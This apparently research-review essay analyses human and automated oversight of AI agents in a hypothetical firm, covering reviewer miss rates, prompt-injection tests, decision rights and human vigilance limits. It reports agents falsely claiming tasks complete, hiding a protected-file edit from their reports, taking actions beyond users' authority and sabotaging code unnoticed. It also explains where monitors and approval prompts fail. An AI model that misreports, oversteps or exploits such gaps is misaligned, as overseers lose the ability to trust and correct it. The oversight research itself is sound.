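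Programming agents may gain more. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. If the firm's agents matched that, their neglect time would rise from 30 minutes to four and a half hours, and fan-out from 8.5 to 68.5. But an overseer has more to catch up on after leaving an agent for four hours. If each request took 12 minutes instead of four, fan-out would be 23.5.

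### Agents that ask other agents first

Some of those other questions could go first to a lead agent, which assigns work to other agents. When four of the firm's agents need the same ruling on an overseas data centre, the lead agent can send the lawyer one question instead of four.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team with one lead agent and 999 helpers. In 28.7 hours, without a researcher steering them, the agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, meaning they wrote a proof that a computer can check step by step. The lead's instructions were to divide the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers' were to check with the lead if a task was unclear. Each agent had a sandbox without internet access. An automated reviewer checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor examined the team's actions offline.

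Two months earlier, Anthropic had published a formal proof of the same theorem. Dozens of agents had produced it in 11 days, with a researcher directing them. The larger team started with 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier proof.

Lead agents can become bottlenecks too. If every helper had asked one question an hour, the lead would have had 3.6 seconds for each answer. The helpers could also use a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes, which probably reduced the number of questions they asked the lead.

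This arrangement suits mathematics unusually well because a program checks every proof. A bad answer from the lead agent may waste time, but it can't get a false theorem accepted. The firm has no such check when it decides whether to accept a 2% chance of a legal dispute to save $20,000. If the lead agent guesses the lawyer's view wrongly, all 12 agents may act on the mistake without the lawyer hearing about it.

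Delegation can also make an action look more authorised than it is. A helper receives the lead agent's instructions in the same form as a user's request, so the helper's reviewer may treat them as the user's wishes. Auto mode therefore checks a task when one agent hands it to another, and checks the helper's actions again before the results go back. Even so, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that a group of agents may be harder to monitor than its members.

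Developers have built smaller hierarchies to review code. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise. They also analysed 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026, containing 12,912 comments. Developers handed review to agents more extensively than any other part of supervision. Some had one agent check another's code and send it back until no problems remained. One developer ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity, because a reviewer told to cover everything tended to give generic advice. People often read the code afterwards, because "agents and humans catch different types of errors".

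The researchers did not measure whether this improves the code. They started with 41,757 posts and selected the threads with the most passages about supervision, so developers with elaborate arrangements are probably overrepresented.

### What a summary can hide

When people see fewer of the agents' actions, they depend more on the agents' own reports. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared such reports with the results of hidden tests. In 11 of 36 steps under one set of instructions, Codex reported that it had completed the task even though its work passed fewer than half of the tests. In one case from *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), an agent changed a protected file and left the change out of its report.

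Information can be lost at each extra layer. If a helper includes the decisive fact in its report 90% of the time, and the lead agent passes it on 90% of the time, the lawyer receives it 81% of the time. The firm should therefore show overseers the exact action and the original document next to the agent's summary.

It could also check a random sample of the actions the reviewer allowed. In the example with 1,000 actions, only about one in 860 allowed actions is harmful, so at four minutes per check, finding one would take an average of 57 hours. Sampling is a slow way to learn how much a good reviewer misses, although it would reveal a bad one quickly.

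### Reviewers that share the same errors

An agent oversteps because it has misread a request or guessed what it was allowed to do. A reviewer built on a similar model may misread the request in the same way and fail to flag the problem.

Suppose the firm adds a second reviewer with the same error rates, and sends an action to a person if either reviewer flags it. If their errors are independent, only 0.12 of the 10 harmful actions get past both, and about 106 actions reach a person. If they always make the same errors, the results are the same as with one reviewer.

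Some developers in the study by Park and colleagues therefore use models from different companies to check one another. This may help less than they hope, because the nine models that Kohli tested came from seven companies and still provided only the equivalent of about two independent votes.

### Who ran the tests

Most of the favourable figures come from companies that sell the agents. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes by hand, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

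Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions planted in outside content could hijack the agents. All 720 attempts failed against each of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with auto mode off, so the test shows little about how much protection the reviewer adds. The developer Willison (2026) welcomed the results but asked for more independent confirmation.

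### The test with 128 ambiguous requests

Independent researchers got much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, delete old files or clean up branches. In one, a user asked it to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also held jobs the agent was supposed to leave alone. Of the 142 actions that went beyond the user's authority, auto mode allowed 115, or 81%.

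Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17%. The figures differ partly because Ji and colleagues included edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't review. These edits made up 51 of the unauthorised actions. The reviewer allowed 64 (70%) of the 91 unauthorised actions that did reach it. It also blocked 32% of the authorised actions it checked.

The choice of cases probably explains most of the remaining gap. Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so all were errors that somebody had noticed. Ji and colleagues deliberately left the limits of each request unclear and put forbidden targets next to permitted ones. They stress that the two rates aren't directly comparable. A firm can't use either rate to estimate how often auto mode would fail on its own work.

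In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the 128 tasks in November with newer software. Claude Code's reviewer missed 54% of the actions outside the user's authority, Codex's missed 93%, and that of Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent, missed 80%. These figures can't be used to rank the reviewers, because each judged only its own agent's actions. Claude Code's agent proposed 24 actions outside the user's authority, and Codex's proposed 84.

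For 132 of the 143 actions, the rule that the agent broke was not in the request or in anything the agent had looked up. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old files, and only the researchers' answer key specified that this meant the user's own files. A person who saw the same information couldn't have known the rule either. Stronger reviewer models did not consistently do better.

Stating the limits of the agent's authority helped far more. When the researchers added a sentence on what the agent could change and who had to own it, the three reviewers missed only 8% to 26% of those 132 actions and also blocked fewer authorised ones. The agents then repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, and none proposed an action outside its authority.

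Some errors remained when the reviewers judged the recorded actions again. Codex's reviewer sometimes correctly classed an action as unauthorised but approved it anyway, because it rated the likely damage as low. Reviewers that received only commands often couldn't tell whose job a number referred to. In a separate comparison of nine models that were told the limits, showing them the results of earlier commands cut the miss rate for job cancellations from 60% to 4%. This supports OpenAI's choice to include those results, though Anthropic's concern about planted instructions still applies.

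Yang and colleagues took the limits from the answer key, so every rule was complete and correct. The 12-agent firm would have to write its own rules, and the purchasing manager and the lawyer might write different ones.

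## Settling authority and responsibility first

A firm's rules for its agents may conflict. Suppose the purchasing manager lets agents buy any service that saves more than $10,000 a year, while the lawyer forbids storing customer records abroad. Buying the overseas analytics service would follow the first rule but break the second, and faster answers or a better reviewer wouldn't settle which rule should prevail. Some researchers therefore think a firm should begin with decision rights, each of which combines the authority to make a certain kind of decision with the duty to answer for it. They think the firm should give each right to someone with the knowledge and time to use it, and only then work out how requests reach that person.

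Routing questions efficiently can make matters worse if nobody has settled who decides what. Say the agent sends the price to the manager, the encryption question to the engineer and one contract clause to the lawyer, and each gives a correct answer within four minutes. The log shows three approvals, but nobody has considered whether the firm should buy the service. If a dispute follows, all three can truthfully say they approved only their own part. Mirsky and colleagues point out that connecting agents and tools doesn't establish who is responsible for a subtask, or how the plan should change when somebody can't do their part.

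When several people could respond to a problem, each may feel less responsible for doing so. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Among those who believed nobody else could hear, 85% reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others could. A question about a purchase is not an emergency, but when three people read it in a shared channel, each has a similar reason to leave it to the others.

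### What an overseer needs

Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, report on a 2025 seminar of specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. The participants named four conditions for effective oversight:

- epistemic access: the overseer can find out what matters about the situation
- causal power: the overseer can change what happens
- self-control: the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow it through
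- fitting intentions: the overseer means to do the job.

In a talk at the seminar, Langer and Sterz argued that an overseer is effective exactly when they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. If they are right, naming the purchasing manager in a firm's policy doesn't make that manager responsible for a data transfer they can neither understand nor stop.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, call people in that position "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame for failures that others caused. Their primer for the research institute Data & Society draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists were testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex perform routine analyses. The team ran the agents under fixed conditions and examined their outputs and logs. Passi and Singh observed the team's discussions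 and talked to its members.

In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly was close to the average, so the result fell within the accepted margin and would have passed a check of the number alone. The team found the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's steps. In another task, an agent that moved data between two programming languages could shift every label by one video frame, because one language counts from zero and the other from one. The resulting graph would still look plausible.

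Such checks take time as well as expertise. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about 29 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so an overseer with four minutes could not have read it all. Their cases show that these failures occur, but not how often. The laboratory team was also looking for failures, and probably had more time to find them than most overseers do.

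Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that the job itself wears down the abilities it requires. This is a position paper that reviews earlier research and contains no new experiment. The three works overlap considerably:

| Condition | Langer and colleagues | Passi and Singh | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Epistemic access | Knowledge and observation | Expertise, awareness of what the agent is doing |
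| Power | Causal power | Control and timely intervention | Approval before consequential actions |
| Fitness for the task | Self-control | Dedicated time, training and staff | Breaks, rotation and shifts |
| Motive | Fitting intentions | Not one of their components | No stake in approval, no output targets |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the works share an author, Passi, and Mitchell and colleagues' advice about roles is based on an earlier paper that Sterz and Langer wrote with others.

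The works differ most in the remedies they propose. Passi and Singh want the companies that build agents and those that deploy them to share responsibility, because users can't inspect what the builder has made illegible. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, but argue that no interface can correct a mismatch between a person's abilities and the system they oversee. They want organisations to move overseers between tasks and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. Langer and colleagues treat oversight as the last of several safeguards, and say a team can divide it among people in different roles.

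The conditions can also conflict in a small firm. Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to have expertise in the task and no stake in the agent's output. If the security engineer asked for the analytics service, the person best able to judge its safety also has a stake in it.

### Decision rights by subject

Passi and Singh advise organisations to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its access, inspect its records, demand that it repeat its work, or contest a result before anyone relies on it. For the 12-agent firm, a list of decision rights might begin like this:

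| Decision | Who decides | Deputy | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and choice of supplier | Purchasing manager | Finance director | The agent doesn't buy |
| Access to customer data | Security engineer | IT manager | The agent gets no access |
| Contract terms and data transfers abroad | Lawyer | Outside law firm | Nobody signs |
| Restarting a stopped agent | Whoever stopped it | Managing director | The agent stays stopped |

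Any of the three overseers should be able to stop an agent, because a mistaken stop usually does little harm. The right to approve actions should be narrower. The list should also separate advice from decisions. The lawyer may have a view on the price, but the agent shouldn't treat an objection to it as a refusal.

Software that sorts requests can take over a person's right to decide without anyone intending it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes sending agents' requests through an orchestrator, a program that decides whether to pass them to a person. It can also start a review itself, for example when costs mount up. If the orchestrator decides that a question about customer data isn't worth the lawyer's time, the lawyer has in effect lost the right to decide. The firm should therefore list the subjects that the orchestrator must always pass on.

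*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that whoever runs this coordinating layer keep oversight coherent when agents delegate to one another. It also recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. The person accountable for the risk should have the right to relax them. The purchasing manager gains most from fast purchases, so the manager shouldn't have the right to waive the lawyer's review.

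### Escalation ladders and safe defaults

The person with the authority to make a decision may be unavailable, so an escalation ladder specifies whom to ask first, how long to wait, whom to ask next, and what happens if nobody replies.

The time limit should depend on what the first person's judgement is worth. Suppose the lawyer is wrong about a contract 5% of the time, a deputy who can answer at once is wrong 10% of the time, and a mistake costs $10,000. The lawyer's answer is then worth $500 more. If the lawyer is away and has a 20% chance of becoming available in any given hour, the average wait is five hours. The agent should therefore wait if delay costs less than $100 an hour, and otherwise ask the deputy.

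Deputies help most when they are available at different times from the person they stand in for. If the lawyer and the deputy each miss the time limit on 20% of requests, independently of each other, 4% of requests get no answer in time. If they attend the same meetings, the figure could be as high as 20%. The deputy also needs the authority to decide and access to the same documents as the lawyer. Otherwise, passing requests on to the deputy only adds delay.

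The firm needs a default for the 4% of requests that nobody answers, which is 40 out of every 1,000. If 1% of requests are harmful, approving all 40 lets through an average of 0.4 harmful actions. At $10,000 each, the expected loss is $4,000. Refusing all 40 delays an average of 39.6 harmless requests, so refusal is the better default if each delay costs less than about $100. Approval by default could also teach an agent whose training rewards completed purchases to send its requests when the overseers are away.

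Doing nothing isn't always safe either. Langer and colleagues discuss a fleet of self-driving cars that make time-critical decisions themselves and pass other difficult situations to a remote overseer. The seminar participants asked whether such a car can always reach a safe state, and found a safe state even harder to define for systems that don't work in real time. For most purchases, the safe state is an unsigned contract. But if the firm's security software expires at midnight, leaving the renewal unsigned would end its protection. A one-month extension would be a better default, and the overseers should approve it in advance.

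The seminar participants also recommended telling the car's overseer, before they take over, where the vehicle is, why it needs help and what the options are. A deputy who has never seen a contract needs the same kind of briefing.

### A purchase that needs security and legal approval

The overseas analytics service involves both customer data and a transfer abroad, so it needs the engineer and the lawyer. With the rights above, the purchase could go as follows:

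1. Software separate from the agent checks which data the service would receive and where it would store them, and marks the request as needing both approvals.
2. The engineer and the lawyer receive the contract and the technical documents at the same time. Each records a decision on their own subject before seeing the other's.
3. If either doesn't answer within four hours, the request goes to that person's deputy. After another four hours, the purchase stays unsigned and the agent moves on to other work.
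4. If either refuses, the manager can't overrule them. The manager can change the purchase, for instance by leaving customer records out, and submit it again. The manager can also appeal to the managing director, who then answers for the decision.
5. If both approve, the manager decides whether to buy and answers for the purchase as a whole.

The last step closes the gap in the earlier example, where three people approved parts and nobody approved the whole.

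Asking both people at once saves time but wastes some work. If each takes two hours on average to reply, with independent and exponentially distributed delays, getting both replies takes an average of four hours when they are asked one after the other and three when they are asked together. If the engineer refuses one request in five, the lawyer spends four minutes on each of those unnecessarily, an average of 0.8 minutes per request.

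Both the engineer and the lawyer sign off, but only the engineer checks the security. Suppose 50 of 1,000 services have a security fault and the engineer catches 90% of them. The other five get through, even with the lawyer's review. A second security reviewer who also missed 10%, independently of the engineer, would reduce the five to 0.5 on average.

### Do two people check better than one?

Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that compares faces on camera with a database, until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. They must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but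 in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so anyone relying on it should check which date is in force.

For other high-risk systems, the Act leaves more to the organisations involved. Langer and colleagues explain that the developer determines suitable oversight measures, and the organisation using the system must assign competent people with enough training, authority and support. These rules do not cover ordinary software purchases.

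The word "separately" in Article 14(5) matters because people who check together may rely on each other. Westbrook, Li and colleagues observed nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, 2021). Hospital rules required two nurses to check 3,563 of the doses. For 3,296 of these, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check, and only 36 were checked independently. The researchers found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors among the doses that required it.

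The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking works. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, perhaps because they had a reason to look closely. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that two-person crews in simulated flights were no better than individuals at avoiding errors caused by relying on an automated aid. Neither study involved AI agents, but both suggest that a second person adds less scrutiny than the people who write the rules assume.

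A little reliance on each other is enough to cancel the benefit of having two reviewers. Suppose each would catch 90% of harmful purchases working alone, but catches only 70% when relying on the other. If their errors are independent, they catch 91% together, for twice the work. If they also tend to miss the same purchases, as reviewers who read the same summary often do, they catch fewer than one of them would alone.

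Mitchell and colleagues suggest a second review for consequential actions but give no evidence that it works. Two of their other proposals could make it more useful. Reviewers could record their own view before seeing a recommendation, and the firm could plant known errors to see who finds them. If the second reviewer catches planted errors when working alone but misses most of those the first reviewer has approved, the second review adds little beyond a formal approval.

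### What developers tell their agents

Agents also have to be told who may decide what. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It distinguishes three kinds of principals, or parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build services on Claude, and users. Anthropic generally gets the most trust and users the least, although operators can't override certain protections for users. Operators can restrict what users may change, or give users more authority, up to the operator's own level.

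This ranking doesn't settle a dispute between the lawyer and the purchasing manager, who would both be users. As the operator, the firm would have to include its list of decision rights in its instructions. It would also need a reliable way to identify who is writing, because otherwise the manager could claim to be the lawyer.

Anthropic wants Claude to be more cautious about unverified messages that loosen its limits than about those that tighten them. If a user's message contains text that supposedly comes from the operator, Claude should normally trust that text only as much as it trusts the user, but it can follow the text if it merely asks for more caution. By the same reasoning, an agent at the firm could act on an unconfirmed report of the lawyer's objection, but should verify a report of the lawyer's approval.

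The January 2026 version also covers agents that direct other agents. A lead agent counts as an operator or user for its helpers, but their replies to it count as information and carry no authority. So if a helper reports that the lawyer has approved a transfer, the lead agent still needs to check that claim. The lead agent's instructions to its helpers do carry authority, even when it is mistaken about the lawyer's view. A firm could reduce the risk of agents acting on such a mistake by keeping approvals in a log that agents can read but not change, and having every agent check it before acting.

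*Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* criticizes the constitution for hardly considering communication between agents. In the same version of the constitution, Anthropic acknowledges that settings with several AI models raise distinctive problems and says it expects to provide more detailed guidance.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a similar ranking, the "chain of command". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that this ranking determines which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. By default, instructions in quoted text or tool results have no authority, which would include instructions in a reply that another agent returns through a tool. The chain of command ranks developers above users, but it again leaves a firm to decide how to rank its own employees.

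Askell and Carlsmith explain in *Claude's Constitution* that supporting oversight means not undermining people with the proper authority to check or stop an AI system. It doesn't mean doing whatever individual users say. For example, a purchasing manager who tells an agent to hide a contract from the lawyer is asking it to do something that would weaken the firm's oversight.

### The cost of fixed roles

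Critics can object that this slows the firm down. Giving each subject to one person brings back separate queues, where requests wait much longer than in a shared one. It also makes each person a single point of failure, since every contract stops if the lawyer is ill.

Some business leaders want to remove such bottlenecks. Passi and Singh discuss an essay by Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha that imagines AI as a coordinating layer that reduces the need for human managers. They reply that some friction keeps people able to understand and correct the work, and that the task is to choose where to keep it. Their argument is reasonable, but neither they nor the other advocates measured how many errors clear roles prevent or how much delay those roles cause.

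The firm can limit this burden by reserving few decisions for one person. If the lawyer writes a standard contract and lets the manager approve any purchase that uses it unchanged, the lawyer keeps the right to decide but spends no time on routine cases. Deputies can cover absences, but each needs training and enough real cases to stay in practice.

Delegation matters most for the engineer. In the earlier example, two-thirds of requests concern security. If the engineer should spend at most 60% of each hour on them, the firm can safely run only six agents until the engineer delegates some decisions.

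## Do people still catch errors when many agents ask?

Limiting the engineer's load to 60% protects the firm only if the engineer judges requests well at that load. In August 2026, Anthropic published a large test of how well people judge approval prompts. The participants missed most dangerous commands, even early in their sessions.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. They worked in a test environment and approved or refused an agent's actions. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an approval prompt, though approving it did no harm. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model reviews proposed actions.

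The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

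Stopping a command whenever either the tester or auto mode objected would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. If their errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 (13.6%). A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands, presumably because some looked less dangerous than others. In the earlier example with 1,000 actions, a person who clicked through everything auto mode had allowed would stop, on average, only 0.06 of the 1.1 harmful actions that remained.

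The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. An overseer who gets eight requests an hour would reach 50 after six and a quarter hours. But fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early on. The decline may also partly reflect who reached the later prompts, since people who approve without reading get through more of them. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command.

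The testers' own projects were not at risk, and an engineer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the trial can't show whether catching one makes people more alert to the next. Anthropic sells the product that did better, and it hasn't published how often the testers and auto mode refused harmless commands in the trial.

Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by their coding agent. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code.

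This weakens the case for sending every blocked action to a person. If auto mode blocks 89 of 100 harmful actions and a person then approves 56% of the blocked ones, 61 harmful actions still go ahead. If people ignored the warnings and approved as often as Anthropic's testers did, 87 would go ahead, about as many as with no automated reviewer. The firm would be much safer if a block stood unless someone gave a specific reason to lift it. Auto mode avoids part of this problem because a blocked agent often finds a safer route instead of asking.

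### What approval rates can and can't show

Careful and careless overseers could both produce the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts about single actions. If 1% of requests are harmful, an overseer who refuses all of those and 2% of the harmless ones will approve about 97% of requests. An overseer who refuses 3% of requests at random will also approve 97%, but will catch only about 3% of the harmful ones.

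Users reject 39% of plans, which is more encouraging. But they may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

People also turn off approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules covered almost any command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, approving a request to run "setup.py" means approving whatever that script contains.

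A long record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that an agent deserves more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

Anthropic compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manual sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is also weak evidence. It covers May and June 2026 and includes only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it.

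Besides the problem that users chose the mode themselves, the percentages leave out every session the safety systems didn't flag. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 100 in manual mode and 300 in auto mode. Manual mode's 6.3% would then be about six harmful sessions and auto mode's 2.4% about seven, so auto mode would be slightly worse. The number of flagged sessions in each mode would settle this, but Anthropic doesn't give it.

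### People miss what they rarely see

Most requests at the 12-agent firm are harmless, and people can miss things simply because they are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched for a target among other items. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, but 30% when only 1% of trials did.

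*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not measurably change.

To see the difference, suppose every request gives an overseer a feeling of suspicion. It averages 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The overseer refuses a request if the suspicion is above a threshold:

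| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests refused | Total errors if 1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 7% | 6.7% |
| 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

The overseer is equally perceptive in both cases. The higher threshold reproduces the 30% miss rate and greatly reduces total errors, so it would be sensible if all errors were equally bad. But if a wrong approval is 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the higher threshold more than doubles the expected harm.

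Expertise doesn't seem to prevent the shift. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers. Feedback after every trial made the shift larger, perhaps because people kept hearing that they had been right to report nothing. The average effect may be too high, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, and fewer than half of the eligible results had enough data to include.

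Approval prompts may also work differently from visual search. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people classified items one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer, people started putting borderline items in it. An overseer who gets no feedback might become stricter as harmful requests become rarer, although Anthropic's testers became more lenient as their sessions went on.

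Most remedies for missed targets have had disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that researchers tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare ones, but these bursts also caused more false alarms. A firm could try something similar by giving overseers a few minutes of practice with many planted harmful requests.

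### Alerts that doctors override

Prescribing software has long given doctors something close to approval prompts. It warns them about problems such as allergies and drug interactions, and they can override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of these overrides appropriate, so a high override rate can be due to bad alerts, careless doctors or both.

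The lowest of those figures matches one from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. Prescribers who received more than 20 such alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with 70% for those who received fewer. Only 85 of the 289 overrides checked were appropriate. But the prescribers with many alerts may have had different patients, so the number of alerts may not have caused the difference.

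In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. The records included almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Each additional reminder per patient visit made clinicians 30% less likely to accept one, so two more would roughly halve the chance. When the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient rose by five percentage points, acceptance fell by 10%.

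Clinicians with many reminders per visit accepted them less often, but a clinician's number of patients or visits made no detectable difference. Acceptance of six new reminders didn't decline over the following months. The study is observational, and accepting a reminder isn't always the right decision. Still, it suggests that the firm should remove repeated requests, such as four agents asking the lawyer about the same data centre, before it worries about how many hours the lawyer works.

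### Noticing a problem and knowing what to do

Robotics research gives more reason for optimism about how many machines people can watch. In Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, five experienced drone operators first checked readings from five drones against a paper checklist, which took five minutes per drone. With a display that showed all the drones at once and marked readings outside the normal range, they detected most faults within about five seconds, whether they had five drones or ten.

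However, finding the source of a fault had taken an average of 13 minutes, and these changes didn't make it any faster. Across the series of studies, one operator could supervise up to 15 drones but control only three.

Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested larger fleets in a simulator with pilots from the delivery company Wing. The pilots' workload didn't differ significantly between 25–30 drones in flight and 80–100, and they stayed well aware of the situation. Adams and colleagues conclude that this debunks the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse. That is too strong a claim for a study with data from six pilots, all of whom supervised the larger fleet in their second session, after some practice. Wing's drones also handle many unexpected events without help, while the firm's agents each need an answer twice an hour.

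A sudden increase in the number of agents may matter more than the number itself. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones and asked for the colour of one that had vanished. Accuracy was lower when the number rose by eight or more between clips than when it stayed the same. Changes of two or four drones had no clear effect.

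The ParallelPilot experiment, which used AI agents, found a similar gap between noticing and controlling. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that helps developers plan parallel work, keeps a record of each session and flags agents that are waiting. Sixteen developers each worked on two projects, one with the dashboard and one without, in varying order. Each project had six programming tasks and a 20-minute limit.

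| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

With ParallelPilot, developers completed 63% more tasks per minute and used about one more agent at peak. They also felt much better at noticing when an agent needed them, but the gains in perceived control and in success at redirecting agents were too small to be significant. Nine developers saw no difference in how easy the agents' output was to verify, four found it easier with ParallelPilot, and three found it easier without.

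Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest gain in control, but the interviews suggest why there may not have been one. Without the dashboard, developers had to work out what each agent was doing whenever they returned to it, which kept the details fresh. The dashboard let them follow overall progress from summaries, and one participant described being "less likely to ask follow-up questions" or inspect the work deeply.

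Long and colleagues planted no errors, and participants didn't have to review the code. The 63% therefore measures speed, and doesn't show whether people miss more errors when they supervise more agents.

### What an approval prompt contains

People miss some errors because of how the approval prompt is designed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared the designs of many approval systems and found that prompts showing a single command, the most common kind in products, give the least information, while abstract plans and previews of file changes give the most.

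In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. In one case, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice data into a file and asks to send that file. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the approval prompt looks harmless unless it shows where the data came from.

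They gave each of 80 volunteers one of four displays. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions:

| Display | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

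Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising them better may have helped further, but that difference could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of unsafe actions. They also approved slightly fewer safe actions, which suggests that some of the improvement came from greater caution. For the firm, an extra 17 seconds per request would add little to the four minutes that an answer already takes.

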